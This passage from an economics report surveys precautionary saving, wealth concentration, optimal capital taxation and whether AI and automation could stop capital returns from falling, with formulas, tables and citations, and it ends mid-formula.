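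How much of this capital the impatient own depends on their income risk. If they are log savers with a discount rate of 4.17% and their incomes switch between 1.2 and 0.8 at a rate of 5% a year, the hand-to-mouth formula implies that they save nothing at any interest rate up to 1.67%. The patient 1% then own everything, as they would without risk. If incomes switch between 1.5 and 0.5 instead, the impatient hold wealth even at interest rates well below zero, so they would keep a buffer at an interest rate of 1%.

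If only one person in ten thousand were patient, r would also stay below 1%. Each patient person would have to own more than 87,000 units if the others held nothing. The bound assumes that these people take the interest rate as given, which is hard to believe, since a few of them could agree to save less and earn more on what they had.

It also assumes that patient people, or heirs with the same tastes, are around forever. Stachurski and Toda analyse an exchange economy in which people have constant incomes but die with probability p each year, and insurers pay survivors extra interest in return for the wealth of those who die. If people differ in patience, the interest rate is *above* the discount rate of at least one group. With log utility, members of such a group multiply their wealth (which here includes the value of their future income) by βR every year they live. With p = 2% and βR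 = 1.01, they double it in 70 years, but only 24% of them live that long. Death limits the group's total wealth, so the interest rate can stay above the group's discount rate.

### Small differences that match the data

In *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, Krusell and Smith (1998) let patience change at random within a family line. The quarterly discount factor is 0.9858, 0.9894 or 0.9930, which correspond to annual discount rates of about 5.9%, 4.4% and 2.8%. At any time, 80% of people have the middle value and 10% have each of the other two. A spell at either extreme lasts fifty years on average, roughly as if children sometimes differed in patience from their parents. The economy otherwise resembles Aiyagari's, with recessions and booms added.

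| | Wealth share of top 1% | Top 5% | Top 20% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody equally patient | 3% | 11% | 35% | 0.25 |
| Patience varies | 24% | 55% | 88% | 0.82 |
| United States | 30% | 51% | 79% | 0.79 |

Krusell and Smith chose the discount factors to reproduce the American distribution, so the close match is not evidence that patience explains it, but it does show how little variation in patience is needed. Small differences matter because people stay patient for decades and desired wealth is very sensitive to the gap between r and ρ. That sensitivity also makes the exact figures fragile. Toda later proved that random patience can produce extreme concentration at the top even without income risk, but found that the degree of concentration depends strongly on the assumed process for patience.

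### Why luck with returns concentrates wealth

Economists describe the top of the wealth distribution by its Pareto exponent ζ. A distribution has a Pareto tail if the share of people who own more than x is proportional to x^(−ζ) when x is large, and a smaller ζ means a heavier tail. Stachurski and Toda cite estimates of about 1.5 for wealth and 2 to 3 for income. If an entire distribution follows this power law, the richest 1% own 21.5% of the total when ζ is 1.5 and 4.6% when ζ is 3.

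No economy in which everybody lives forever, has the same constant patience and earns the same riskless return can reproduce these estimates. Stachurski and Toda prove this in a theorem whose assumptions they corrected in 2020. When βR < 1, rich savers spend more than the interest they earn, so next year's wealth is at most a fixed fraction of this year's, plus new income. With log utility and βR = 0.99, that fraction is about 0.99, and half of a windfall is gone after 70 years. Because the effect of past windfalls fades, the wealth distribution cannot have a heavier tail than the income distribution.

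Random returns change this, because they multiply wealth instead of adding to it. Consider a rich saver with log utility and β = 0.96, who consumes about 4% of wealth each year. The return is either 25% or −18.75%, with equal odds and independently from year to year, for an average of 3.1%. Wealth is therefore multiplied by

0.96 × 1.25 = 1.2 or 0.96 × 0.8125 = 0.78.

The average factor is 0.99, the same as if the return were always 3.1%. But about one saver in a thousand has ten good years in a row and becomes six times as rich.

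To find the exponent, note that anybody who owns more than x this year owned either more than x/1.2 last year and had a good year, or more than x/0.78 and had a bad one. (Wages are too small to matter for the very rich.) If the share of people above x is proportional to x^(−ζ) in both years, then

1 = ½(1.2^ζ + 0.78^ζ),

which gives ζ of about 1.45, close to the estimate for actual wealth. Average wealth is finite because ζ is above 1, and ζ is above 1 because wealth shrinks on average. No individual faces a ceiling, though. Over a long enough time, every saver's wealth will at some point exceed any given amount.

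### When total wealth stays finite

Ma and colleagues, in *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth*, find general conditions under which wealth settles into a stable distribution although patience, returns and incomes all vary. They measure the long-run growth of a random factor X by

G(X) = lim (E[X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ])^(1/n), as n goes to infinity,

which is simply the average of X if its values are independent. For the saver to have a well-defined best plan, they require G(β) < 1 and G(βR) < 1. Patience may thus exceed 1 at times, and βR may too, as long as neither does so for too long on average.

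For wealth to settle down they also require

s × G(R) < 1,

where s, which must be below 1, is an upper limit on the share of their wealth that people save. With constant relative risk aversion γ and independent returns, they can set s = (β E[R^(1−γ)])^(1/γ). Log savers have s = β, so the last two conditions are the same.

The wealth of more cautious savers is harder to keep within bounds. With γ = 3 and the returns in the example, β E[R^(1−γ)] is 1.03, so s is above 1 and the condition fails. The previous section used a version of this expression to determine when people who live off their wealth consume almost none of it. Very rich savers do the same here because they fear bad returns.

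The persistence of returns also matters. Suppose a saver's return is 6% half the time and zero the other half, with a 5% chance each year of switching from one to the other. The average return is 3%, but G(R) is 1.037, because people who keep the high return for many years come to own most of the money. If the yearly chance of switching is 1%, G(R) rises to 1.051. Log savers with a discount rate of 4.17% meet the condition in the first case but not in the second, where average wealth would be infinite, so returns would have to fall.

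If people kept their returns forever, the best investor's return would have to be below the discount rate ρ for total wealth to stay finite. Otherwise, that investor would keep accumulating. A lasting talent for investing therefore has much the same effect as unusual patience, however few people have it.

People's returns differ persistently. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2018), in *The Income Fluctuation Problem with Capital Income Risk*, cite twelve years of Norwegian tax records in which individuals' average returns on net worth have a standard deviation of 8%. Richer people tend to earn higher returns. In the simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the richest 1% end up with about 12% of wealth when the dispersion of persistent returns is 0.03, 24% when it is 0.05, and 39% when it is 0.07. The wealth distribution still stabilizes, partly because people die and others take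 their place.

### What the richest consume

A model with random returns can match the top of the wealth distribution but be wrong about why the rich stop getting richer. Hu (2026), in *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models*, points out that if people save at most a share s of their wealth, they consume at least 1 − s of it. For example, a log saver with β = 0.96 who owns 25 million consumes at least a million a year. The consumption distribution therefore has at least as heavy a tail as the wealth distribution.

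Hu estimated the tail exponents of wealth and consumption from household surveys. In Germany the exponent is 1.6 for wealth and 4.1 for consumption, and in Italy it is 1.6 and 3.4. Consumption has the thinner tail in all seven countries whose surveys include weights. The estimates for four of these countries passed checks that Hu had set in advance, and in three of the four the difference remained significant after a correction for testing several countries at once.

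If these tails continue beyond the richest households in the surveys, then among richer and richer people the fraction who consume any given share of their wealth, such as 4% or 1%, must go to zero. In the standard models wealth stays finite because the rich consume enough of it, but the very richest seem to consume less than the models require. A model could allow for this by dropping the limit on the share that people save, but the usual proof that wealth settles down depends on that limit. Something else, such as death, taxes or division among heirs, may have to help keep wealth finite.

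### When the risk lies in one's own business

So far, savers have taken their returns as given. If the risk comes from capital itself, people can avoid it by investing less, so the risk may lower total capital, whereas Aiyagari found that labor income risk raises it.

In *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Investment Risk and Aggregate Saving*, Angeletos (2006) studies an economy in which every household owns a firm and cannot invest in anyone else's. Each firm's productivity is random, and its owner cannot insure against a bad year. Wages are safe, and households can lend to or borrow from each other at a riskless rate r.

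That rate must be below ρ, for the same reason as before. In Aiyagari's economy capital is riskless and earns r, so a lower r means more capital. In Angeletos's economy investing in a firm is risky, so capital has to earn r plus a risk premium on average. If the premium is larger than the gap between r and ρ, capital earns more than ρ, and there is less of it than with full insurance.

Which of the two is larger depends on how people respond to a worse return. Risk makes investment less attractive, much as a lower return would, and so pulls saving in both directions, as in the previous section. The pull towards less saving is stronger the higher the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (how readily people shift consumption between periods when the return changes). The pull towards more saving is weak if the business is a small part of what people own. Write φ for the value of private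 firms as a share of their owners' total wealth, including the value of their future wages. Angeletos shows that capital is below the full-insurance level if the elasticity is greater than

φ/(2 − φ).

The formula is exact in continuous time. With US values for the saving rate and capital's share of income, φ is about 0.17 and the threshold is 0.09. If people without assets account for half of all consumption, investors have less wage income, φ is about 0.33, and the threshold is 0.2. Estimates of the elasticity range from near zero to about 2, but most estimates for shareholders are around 1, so the condition probably holds.

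Angeletos calibrates the economy with Aiyagari's values of α, β and δ. The elasticity is 1 and γ is 3, with preferences that allow the elasticity to differ from 1/γ. People without assets account for half of consumption.

| Standard deviation of the return on one's own firm | Riskless rate r | Risk premium | Gross saving rate | Output compared with full insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | 4.2% | – | 23.6% | – |
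| 20% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 19.8% | −9% |
| 40% | 2.8% | 7.9% | 15.2% | −22% |
| 20%, half of capital in diversified firms | 3.9% | 1.7% | 21.6% | −8% |

In the second row, lenders earn 3.4%, less than ρ, while capital earns 6.4% on average, more than ρ. The capital stock is 24% smaller than with full insurance. The last row adds a second group of firms whose risks investors can diversify away. These firms are less productive, but they can raise money at the riskless rate, so they use more capital per worker than they would under full insurance. Their extra capital offsets part of the lost investment but little of the lost output, because resources move away from the more productive firms.

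These effects are large compared with Aiyagari's. With γ = 3 and an elasticity of 1/3, investment risk lowers the saving rate by 2.6 percentage points, whereas earnings risk raises it by about 0.24 percentage points in a comparable case in Aiyagari. Earnings risk matters less to people as they get richer, but investment risk remains important because someone with twice the wealth puts twice as much into the business. Lower investment also reduces wages, which makes people even less willing to take risks.

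The 20% figure is a judgement, since nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk that private owners face. (A single listed share has a standard deviation of about 50%.) The sign of the effect can also change. Covas (2006) often found more capital than under full insurance in a similar economy where owners had no wages, no safe asset and an elasticity that Angeletos equates to 1/2. This agrees with the formula, because without other wealth φ is 1, so the threshold is 1 and an elasticity of 1/2 is below it.

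The high average return on capital is available only to people who bear the risk of a single firm. An equally patient saver who could spread money over all the private firms would earn 6.4% almost safely, and would keep accumulating until that return fell below ρ. So whether the return on capital falls below ρ depends both on how patient savers are and on whether they can pool the risks of investing.

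Total capital in Angeletos's economy is constant in the long run, but wealth becomes ever more unequally distributed. Each year, each investor's wealth, including the value of future wages, is multiplied by a random factor that averages exactly 1. If φ is 0.3 and the standard deviation of returns is 20%, then a century after an equal start, one investor in six has at least 1.8 times the median wealth. After four centuries, one in six has at least 3.3 times the median. Angeletos notes that replacing a small, randomly chosen fraction of households each year with new ones of average wealth would stop inequality from growing indefinitely and hardly affect the totals.

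## Whether savers together accumulate too much

Total wealth stops growing in nearly all of these economies, but the level it reaches may be bad for the savers themselves. To judge this, we need a benchmark for the market outcome.

Aiyagari's economy always has more capital than the full-insurance benchmark, which is one possible standard for judging whether people save too much. But people who can insure against every risk don't need a reserve, so the comparison doesn't show how much uninsured people should save.

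Another standard is the golden rule, the capital stock that allows the highest constant consumption. One more unit of capital produces r + δ a year and takes δ to maintain, so it adds to consumption as long as r is positive. An economy without growth therefore reaches the golden rule at r = 0, and a growing one reaches it when r equals the growth rate. With Aiyagari's values of α and δ, consumption per worker is 1.41 at the full-insurance stock of 5.4 units, 1.49 at the golden-rule stock of 10.5, and 0.96 at 31 units, where r is −4%. An economy with 31 units could consume some of its capital now and still consume more in every later year than if it kept all 31.

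The golden rule takes no account of impatience. To raise the capital stock from 5.4 units to 10.5, people would have to give up more than three years' consumption to gain about 0.09 units a year, a return of 1.7%. Someone who discounts the future at 4.2% would refuse. A market rate between zero and ρ means there is more capital than under full insurance and less than under the golden rule. Neither comparison is enough to tell whether people who cannot buy insurance would be better off saving a different amount.

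### How one person's saving affects everyone else

At the full-insurance capital stock, another unit of capital produces 0.12 units of output a year, which its owner receives. It also makes capital less scarce relative to labour, so everybody else's capital earns 0.078 less in total and total wages rise by the same amount. Savers ignore this transfer because they take prices as given.

Under full insurance they can ignore it without harm, because a small gain to one person is worth as much as an equal loss to another. Without insurance, it matters who gains. Suppose that extra saving moves an amount T per head from capital income to wages. Somebody who owns a units of capital and supplies e units of labour, when the averages are K and L, gains

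T × (e/L − a/K).

People gain if their share of the economy's labour is larger than their share of its capital.

Dávila, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Constrained Efficiency in the Neoclassical Growth Model with Uninsurable Idiosyncratic Shocks*, ask whether an imaginary planner could use this effect to make people better off. The planner can tell each person how much to save but cannot transfer anything between people or insure them, and firms still compete. The planner maximizes the expected utility of people who all start out equal and do not yet know how lucky they will be. An economy is constrained efficient if such a planner could not improve on it.

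In their simplest case, identical people save the same amount in one period and work in the next, when their earnings turn out high or low. Suppose each receives 36 from capital and either 32 or 96 from work, with equal odds, for a total of 68 or 132. If everybody had saved slightly less, so that 1 per head moved from wages to capital income, the totals would be 68.5 and 131.5, and less of each person's income would be risky. The lower capital stock would also reduce output, but savers were already indifferent between saving and consuming their last unit, so a small cut in saving would do them almost no harm. Everyone would be better off before learning their earnings, so the market accumulates too much capital. The proof requires only that people dislike risk and that the marginal product of capital falls as capital grows.

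When people live longer, their wealth depends more on past luck. Someone who has had bad years might hold a tenth of the average wealth and earn 60% of the average wage. In the same example, this person receives 3.6 from capital and 38.4 from work. Extra saving now helps them, because moving 1 per head from capital income to wages takes away 0.1 and adds 0.6. In an earlier version of the article, Davila, Hong and colleagues (2005) explain this with a third period. People who were lucky in the second period carry more savings into the third, so a higher return would benefit those who had already done well.

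### How far the market is from the best outcome

The planner's rule for saving is the Euler inequality with one more term,

u′(c) ≥ βR E[u′(c′)] + Δ,

where Δ is the discounted average of T × (e/L − a/K) next period, with each person weighted by marginal utility. The poorest consumers have the highest marginal utility and count the most. If they depend mainly on wages, Δ is positive and people should save more. If they depend mainly on what they own, people should save less.

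Dávila and colleagues compute the long-run result for three versions of the economy.

| Economy | r under full insurance | r in the market | r in the constrained optimum | Best capital stock compared with the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long unemployment | 4.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 2% smaller |
| Realistic wealth inequality | 12.7% | 4.1% | −2.9% | 3.9 times as large |
| Aiyagari's earnings risk | 4.2% | 4.0% | positive | somewhat larger |

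In the unemployment economy, 5% of people are out of work at any time and earn almost nothing. Unemployment lasts 2.6 years on average. Wealth is fairly equal, so the poorest consumers are poor more because they earn little in wages than because they have little wealth. Lower wages therefore hardly hurt them, and savers together accumulate slightly too much capital.

In the second economy, earnings take the values 1, 5.29 and 46.55. About 6% of people are at the top level, and each year they have an 8% chance of falling to the middle one, which makes them save a great deal. The richest 5% own 53% of the wealth, close to the American figure of 58%. Here the poorest live on wages, and the planner wants far more capital. (The article's text puts the best stock at 3.65 times the market's, but the figures in its table give 3.9.)

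The capital stock at this optimum is well above the golden-rule level. Based on the figures for output and capital, wages are 63% higher than in the market but total consumption is 7% lower, because nearly a third of all wages goes to replace what people's wealth loses each year. A planner who could make transfers would run down the capital and share out the proceeds, but this planner can help the unlucky only through high wages and so accepts the waste.

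So the same kind of market, with the same mechanism limiting accumulation, can end up with too much capital or too little. The size of the gap in the second economy is less certain than its direction. To get a market rate near 4% despite such large risks, Dávila and colleagues had to assume that savers discount the future at 12.7% a year. They also assumed that all inequality comes from luck with earnings, whereas Krusell and Smith matched much the same wealth distribution with small differences in patience. If the poor are poor partly because they preferred to consume early, the case for raising their wages as a form of insurance is weaker. Dávila and colleagues acknowledge that why people save different amounts may matter for the result.

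Whether people save too much also depends on the kind of risk they face. If they faced unpredictable medical bills instead of unpredictable wages, a change in the wage would not make their incomes any safer. In a two-period model, the market outcome would then be constrained efficient. Over longer lives, the bills would still make wealth unequal, and people would save too little.

### Who should do the extra saving

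Δ is the same for everyone, but it affects the rich most because their marginal utilities are small. In the economy with realistic inequality, the planner makes the rich save more and lets the poor save less. Taxes and subsidies could achieve this without transfers between people if a lump-sum charge on each person funded that person's subsidy. The luckiest savers would need a subsidy that added more than 14 percentage points to their return. Wealth inequality hardly changes, because the rich save more but earn a much lower return.

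With Aiyagari's earnings risk, total capital settles down under the planner's solution, but wealth inequality grows forever. The richer someone becomes, the more Δ outweighs that person's own wish to consume, so the luckiest keep accumulating without limit. In the economy with realistic inequality, the negative interest rate still limits each person's wealth, but there is no limit when the rate is positive. A planner would therefore not always want to keep the limit that impatience places on individual wealth in the market.

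### Aiyagari's case for taxing capital

A government that cannot set each person's saving can still tax income from capital. Chamley (1986) showed that the best long-run rate for this tax is zero in a wide class of models without uninsurable risk. Lucas (1990) put the American rate at 36% and estimated that abolishing the tax would be worth about 1% of consumption, after allowing for the consumption given up to build more capital. Aiyagari (1995), in *Optimal Capital Income Taxation with Incomplete Markets, Borrowing Constraints, and Constant Discounting*, argued that with uninsurable risk the best rate is positive even in the long run.

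The argument compares the return on capital before and after tax. Suppose the government spends one unit less on public services this year and issues one unit less debt. Savers hold the same total wealth as before, so one more unit of it is capital. Next year the government can spend an extra 1 + r on services, where r is the return before tax. Under the best policy, this switch must bring no gain. If spending on services is constant in the long run, then β(1 + r) must equal 1, so the return before tax must equal ρ. The government behaves like a fully insured saver because the risks to individuals average out in its budget.

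The return that savers keep must nevertheless be below ρ, as it is without a tax. Issuing more public debt cannot raise it to ρ, because tax revenue limits the debt the government can support. Only a tax can separate the returns before and after tax. If ρ were 4.17% and savers kept 3.41%, as in Mukoyama's version, the tax would take 18% of the income from capital. For the tax to take 36%, savers would have to keep 2.7%. Aiyagari suggested that a reasonable version of the model could justify the American rate.

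This policy lowers capital to the full-insurance level, whereas the planner of Dávila and colleagues often wants to raise it. The conclusions differ because the two have different policies available. Aiyagari's government can tax the rich and spend the money on services for everyone, so it does not need high wages to help the poor. Aiyagari also distinguished this "excess" capital from an inefficiently high stock in the usual sense, since r in the untaxed economy may well be above the golden-rule rate.

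### Does the best policy ever settle down?

Aiyagari assumed that under the best policy the economy converges to a steady state with positive consumption, and acknowledged in a footnote that this seemed difficult to guarantee. Chen, Chien and Yang (2017), in *Implementing the Modified Golden Rule*, pointed to a related assumption, that the value the government places on an extra unit of resources converges to a finite number.

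Chien and Wen (2024), in *The Ramsey Steady-State Conundrum in Heterogeneous-Agent Economies*, prove that with the usual utility function and γ of at least 1, no such steady state exists. The government can always borrow at a rate below ρ. If it borrows 100 at 3% and repays after fifty years, it owes 438, but people who discount at 4% value that at only 62 today. The government therefore has an incentive to keep bringing consumption forward as long as the rate stays below ρ. In the only remaining steady state, consumption approaches zero and the tax on labour approaches 100%.

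Using a different method, Auclert, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Long-Run Fiscal Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, also find no ordinary steady state in many standard versions of the model. They emphasise a different cause, which is that people who expect high labour taxes in the future work more now. A higher future tax can therefore increase total labour supply when later work is discounted. Where a steady state exists, the labour tax is usually above 90%. They disagree with Chien and Wen about some cases, finding possible steady states with log utility when earnings are very unequal or people hardly adjust their hours.

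These recommendations are strange, and they assume a government that can commit to its policies forever and discounts the distant future as heavily as its citizens do. Auclert and colleagues obtain a long-run labour tax of 46% in their economy with capital if the government's annual discount rate is 1.3 percentage points lower than its citizens'. That gap is roughly what would arise if people ignored everything after their own deaths. Aiyagari's result also holds up better if, as he assumed, wealth does not affect how much people want to work. For that case, Acikgoz, Hagedorn and colleagues computed a steady state in which the return before tax equals ρ, and Auclert and colleagues reproduced it.

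Dyrda and Pedroni (2023), in *Optimal Fiscal Policy in a Model with Uninsurable Idiosyncratic Income Risk*, study the whole path of taxes and find that taxing capital is useful early on mainly because it redistributes, since wealth is unequal and cannot shrink quickly. *Optimal Ramsey Taxation in Heterogeneous Agent Economies with Quasi-Linear Preferences* separates redistribution from the amount of capital and finds that, in its model, the best long-run capital tax is zero if the tax does not redistribute wealth, even when r is below ρ.

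Le Grand and Ragot (2025), in *Optimal Fiscal Policy with Heterogeneous Agents and Capital*, show that the long-run tax can be positive if people are sometimes at their borrowing limit, but that such a steady state exists only for some utility functions. The best tax can also be negative. Gottardi, Kajii and Nakajima (2011), in *Optimal Taxation and Constrained Inefficiency in an Infinite-Horizon Economy with Incomplete Markets*, find that in a related economy, a government with no debt and no spending to fund should tax risky earnings and use the revenue to subsidise capital. An interest rate below ρ is therefore a sign that people are saving as a precaution, but not enough to show that they should save less.

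## Production in which machines replace labour: when returns stop falling

In Aiyagari's economy, the return on capital falls because more and more machines share a fixed number of workers. AI and robots could weaken this mechanism. If people can use their savings to build machines that do workers' jobs, saving adds to the supply of labour as well as capital.

### A test for endless accumulation

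Earlier sections showed that the interest rate must be below ρ in a stationary equilibrium, because otherwise average marginal utility could not stay constant. They also showed that competing firms rent capital until its marginal product, net of depreciation, equals the interest rate. So no stationary equilibrium exists if the net marginal product stays at or above ρ however much capital there is.

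We can see what happens instead by applying the earlier averaging argument to a distribution of wealth that may change over time. If βR never falls below, say, 1.01, average marginal utility shrinks by about 1% a year or more and approaches zero. People who consume little have high marginal utility, so the share of people who consume less than any given amount must also approach zero. Total consumption therefore grows without bound, which is possible only if capital does too.

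Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, describes the same test with supply and demand curves. For capital to grow without bound, its return must exceed depreciation plus impatience at every level of the capital stock, including levels nobody can yet imagine, so high returns during a boom are not enough.

### How easily machines must replace workers

Economists measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines by the elasticity of substitution σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the rental rate of capital, firms use σ% more capital per worker. The standard production function with a constant σ is

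Y = [αK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

and the marginal product of capital is α(Y/K)^(1/σ). As σ approaches 1 the function turns into Aiyagari's K^α L^(1−α).

If σ is above 1, firms can produce without any labour. Once K is enormous, the labour term hardly matters and output is close to α^(σ/(σ−1)) × K. Another unit of capital then always adds the same amount, so the marginal product has a floor:

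α^(σ/(σ−1)).

With α = 0.36 and σ = 2, the marginal product of capital has a floor of 0.36² = 13.0%. Subtracting depreciation of 8% leaves a return of 5.0%, which is above Aiyagari's discount rate ρ of 4.17%, so accumulation never stops. With σ = 1.5, the floor is 0.36³ = 4.7%, or −3.3% after depreciation, so accumulation eventually stops.

| σ | Lowest possible net return | Capital per worker when r = ρ | Capital's share of income |
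|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −8.0% | 2.1 | 21% |
| 1 | −8.0% | 5.4 | 36% |
| 1.5 | −3.3% | 24 | 62% |
| 1.9 | 3.6% | 2,200 | 96% |
| 2 | 5.0% | no limit | approaches 100% |
| 3 | 13.6% | no limit | approaches 100% |

The dividing line is a σ of about 1.94. It would be 1.74 if even a small group of people discounted the future at only 1% a year, because the interest rate has to be below the discount rate of the most patient savers.

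When σ is 2, returns still fall as capital grows, but not far enough to stop growth. With one worker, the net return is 5.0% + 23%/√K, which gives 14.9% at 5.4 units of capital, 7.3% at 100 units and 5.2% at 10,000. Growth is slow, though. In the long run, log savers multiply their wealth each year by βR = 0.96 × 1.05 = 1.008, so it takes about 90 years to double. With σ = 3, it would grow by 9% a year.

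An equilibrium exists just below the dividing line, but it is very different from Aiyagari's. With σ = 1.9, the interest rate must lie between 3.6% and 4.17%, so precautionary saving can hardly lower it and almost entirely adds to capital. This effect is weaker at σ = 1.5, where a fall in the interest rate from 4.17% to 3% goes with 51% more capital, compared with 17% in Aiyagari's case.

These results depend on each economy producing one unit of output from one unit of capital and one of labour. If productivity doubles, the floor under returns doubles too. At σ = 1.5, productivity has to rise 2.6-fold before accumulation becomes endless, which would take about 48 years at 2% growth a year. At σ = 1.1, it has to rise more than 9,000-fold. At σ = 1 or less, the floor is zero however much overall productivity rises, which is why economists care so much about whether σ is above 1.

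### Whether AI raises the elasticity

Most economists think σ has been below 1 so far. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a recent estimate by Young of 0.4 to 0.5. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds robustly low substitutability for the United States. They also argue that if σ had been above 1, each improvement in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

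Trammell and Patel expect machines to become true substitutes for labour. An extra hammer is of little use without another worker to swing it, but a robot can work without one. Capital accumulation by the rich would then no longer lower returns or raise wages, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

Albrecht accepts that easier substitution would raise capital's share but disputes that it would reach 100%. In an intermediate case, such as the row for σ = 1.5, machines replace workers fairly easily but accumulation still ends, with capital's share at perhaps 50% to 70%. Past estimates of σ cannot settle the disagreement because they come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work.

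### The price of a machine that does a worker's job

An elasticity is hard to picture, so consider a machine that does everything one worker does. Suppose production still follows Aiyagari's formula, with L now counting machine workers as well as human ones. At an interest rate of ρ, firms use 5.4 units of ordinary capital for each worker of either kind and pay a wage of 1.18. Somebody who buys a machine worker for P units earns 1.18/P a year, less depreciation of 8%. This return exceeds ρ if

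1.18/P > 0.0417 + 0.08,

that is, if P is below 9.7 units, or about eight years' wages. People then never stop building machine workers and the equipment for them to use. At a price of 5 units, the return on both would settle at 10.6% a year. The human wage would fall to 0.93, because no firm pays a person more than it would pay to rent the machine.

The result requires people to build both kinds of capital. A million robot drivers, for example, would bring in little rental income without more trucks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that when AI substitutes perfectly for labour, its rental is tied to the wage, and both fall if the stock of AI grows while other capital stays the same.

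Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives a constant return for computing power under much weaker assumptions about production. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computation. Some of this work is a bottleneck, meaning that growth eventually stalls unless more of it gets done or its value rises without limit. As computing power grows, it takes over at least part of every bottleneck task. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

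Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is computing power, H is the computation needed to replace all human workers, and A is a constant. A doubling of Q no longer lowers the value of an extra unit, which stays at A.

The return may not become constant for a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. All computers together would then match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and their capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion. AI may need less computation than a brain, however. More importantly for this report, Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit, without asking whether savers would want to pay for that growth. They would if A, divided by the cost of a unit of computing power, exceeded depreciation plus ρ.

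Depreciation could be high. Albrecht points out that the rapid progress that makes AI a good substitute for labour also makes last year's hardware obsolete, and he thinks it plausible that the most advanced equipment loses 30% of its value a year. With impatience of 3%, capital would then have to earn 33% a year to keep accumulating. In the example above, buying ever more machine workers would be worthwhile only if each cost at most three years' wages, down from eight. In the production function with constant elasticity, the necessary σ would rise from 1.94 to about 20.

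But obsolescence is a less reliable brake than wear. Old machines lose value because new ones are better or cheaper, so each unit of savings also buys more each year. Suppose that machine prices fall by 20% a year, physical wear takes 5% and impatience adds 4%, so the required return is about 29%. A unit of savings that buys enough machinery to earn 15% this year buys nearly twice as much in three years and earns 29%. Continued progress eventually raises the return above any fixed hurdle, and if progress stops, the obsolescence ends too, which lowers the required return.

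### Jobs that machines cannot do

Even a few tasks that resist automation can bring back falling returns. Jones and Tonetti model production as a large set of tasks, each of which either workers or machines can do, and set the elasticity of substitution *between tasks*, here written ε, at 0.3. This makes tasks "weak links": no amount of one can make up for the lack of another. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, output would be multiplied by

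(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε)).

If cognitive work makes up a third of the economy, infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by only 18%. If machines did all but 5% of tasks, output would be about 3.6 times as high, not counting any improvement in the workers who did the rest.

Capital's marginal product must then approach zero, because no amount of capital can push output past that limit. Impatient savers stop accumulating capital long before output reaches the limit. If 8% of capital wore out every year, even people who consumed nothing could not maintain a stock worth more than 45 years of today's output.

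If machines eventually do every task, output becomes proportional to capital and the productivity of capital keeps rising, so growth accelerates without limit. Jones and Tonetti simulate this case, one in which some essential tasks always need people, and one in which the share of tasks done by people approaches zero but never reaches it. When machines improve at the pace seen in American business since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. When machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise argues that growth speeds up only once machines have replaced people in the vast majority of weak links.

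These simulations fix investment at 20% of output, whatever the return. This assumption matters most when some tasks always need people. In that case, capital's share of income goes to zero while people keep investing, so the net return falls to minus the depreciation rate, −5%. Savers like those in Aiyagari's model would invest less and earn a higher return.

Even with a low elasticity, returns may not fall if accumulation changes which tasks machines can do. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), economic activity produces data, which helps firms automate. Data and capital each have diminishing returns on their own, but together they can make output infinite in finite time, even if σ is below 1. The production function at any moment may then look like Aiyagari's, with returns that fall as capital grows, while new automation keeps raising them.

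So the case for falling returns depends on whether there is some essential work that machines will never be able to do. As examples of such work, Jones and Tonetti suggest comforting a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Restrepo argues that more computation could make up for the lack of a human touch, and that work people merely prefer to have done by other people need not hold back growth. Neither position rests on evidence about machines much more capable than today's, and because the paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, growth statistics are unlikely to show soon which is right.

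### Land, energy and materials

Machines that could do all human work would still need space, energy and raw materials. Suppose output is proportional to M^0.95 × T^0.05, where M is the stock of machines and T is a fixed supply of natural resources. Owners of resources then receive 5% of income, which Trammell and Patel say is about their share today. Each doubling of M lowers the marginal product of machines by 3.4%, so returns eventually fall below any positive rate.

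Returns fall slowly as machines accumulate. If machines start with a marginal product of 20%, their number has to increase about 20,000-fold before it reaches 12.2%, where the net return equals Aiyagari's ρ. If resources received 20% of income, a 12-fold increase would be enough. Resources' share of income would probably rise if machines could not easily do without land or energy. Trammell and Patel expect the share to approach 100% as solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time before then.

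Shortages of electricity and chips are less permanent because people can build more power plants and chip factories. Albrecht notes that returns would fall more slowly if robots could mine their own materials, generate their own power and make their own parts.

Shortages of power or chips make data centers slower and more expensive to build, which lowers the return on investing in them now. These shortages may last for years, but unlike a shortage of land, they can be relieved by more investment in grids and factories. They are therefore evidence about how fast machines can multiply over the next decade, but not much evidence about long-run returns.

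### Saving for a share of AI labour

People may also start saving for a world of machine labour before it arrives. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) studies households who expect that AI will one day do all the work, and that whoever is rich then will control most of this AI labour.

In each year there is some probability p that transformative AI arrives. Productivity growth then jumps, and AI replaces all human labour. The total amount of labour stays the same, but each household now receives the wages of a number of AI workers, in proportion to

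(k/K)^λ,

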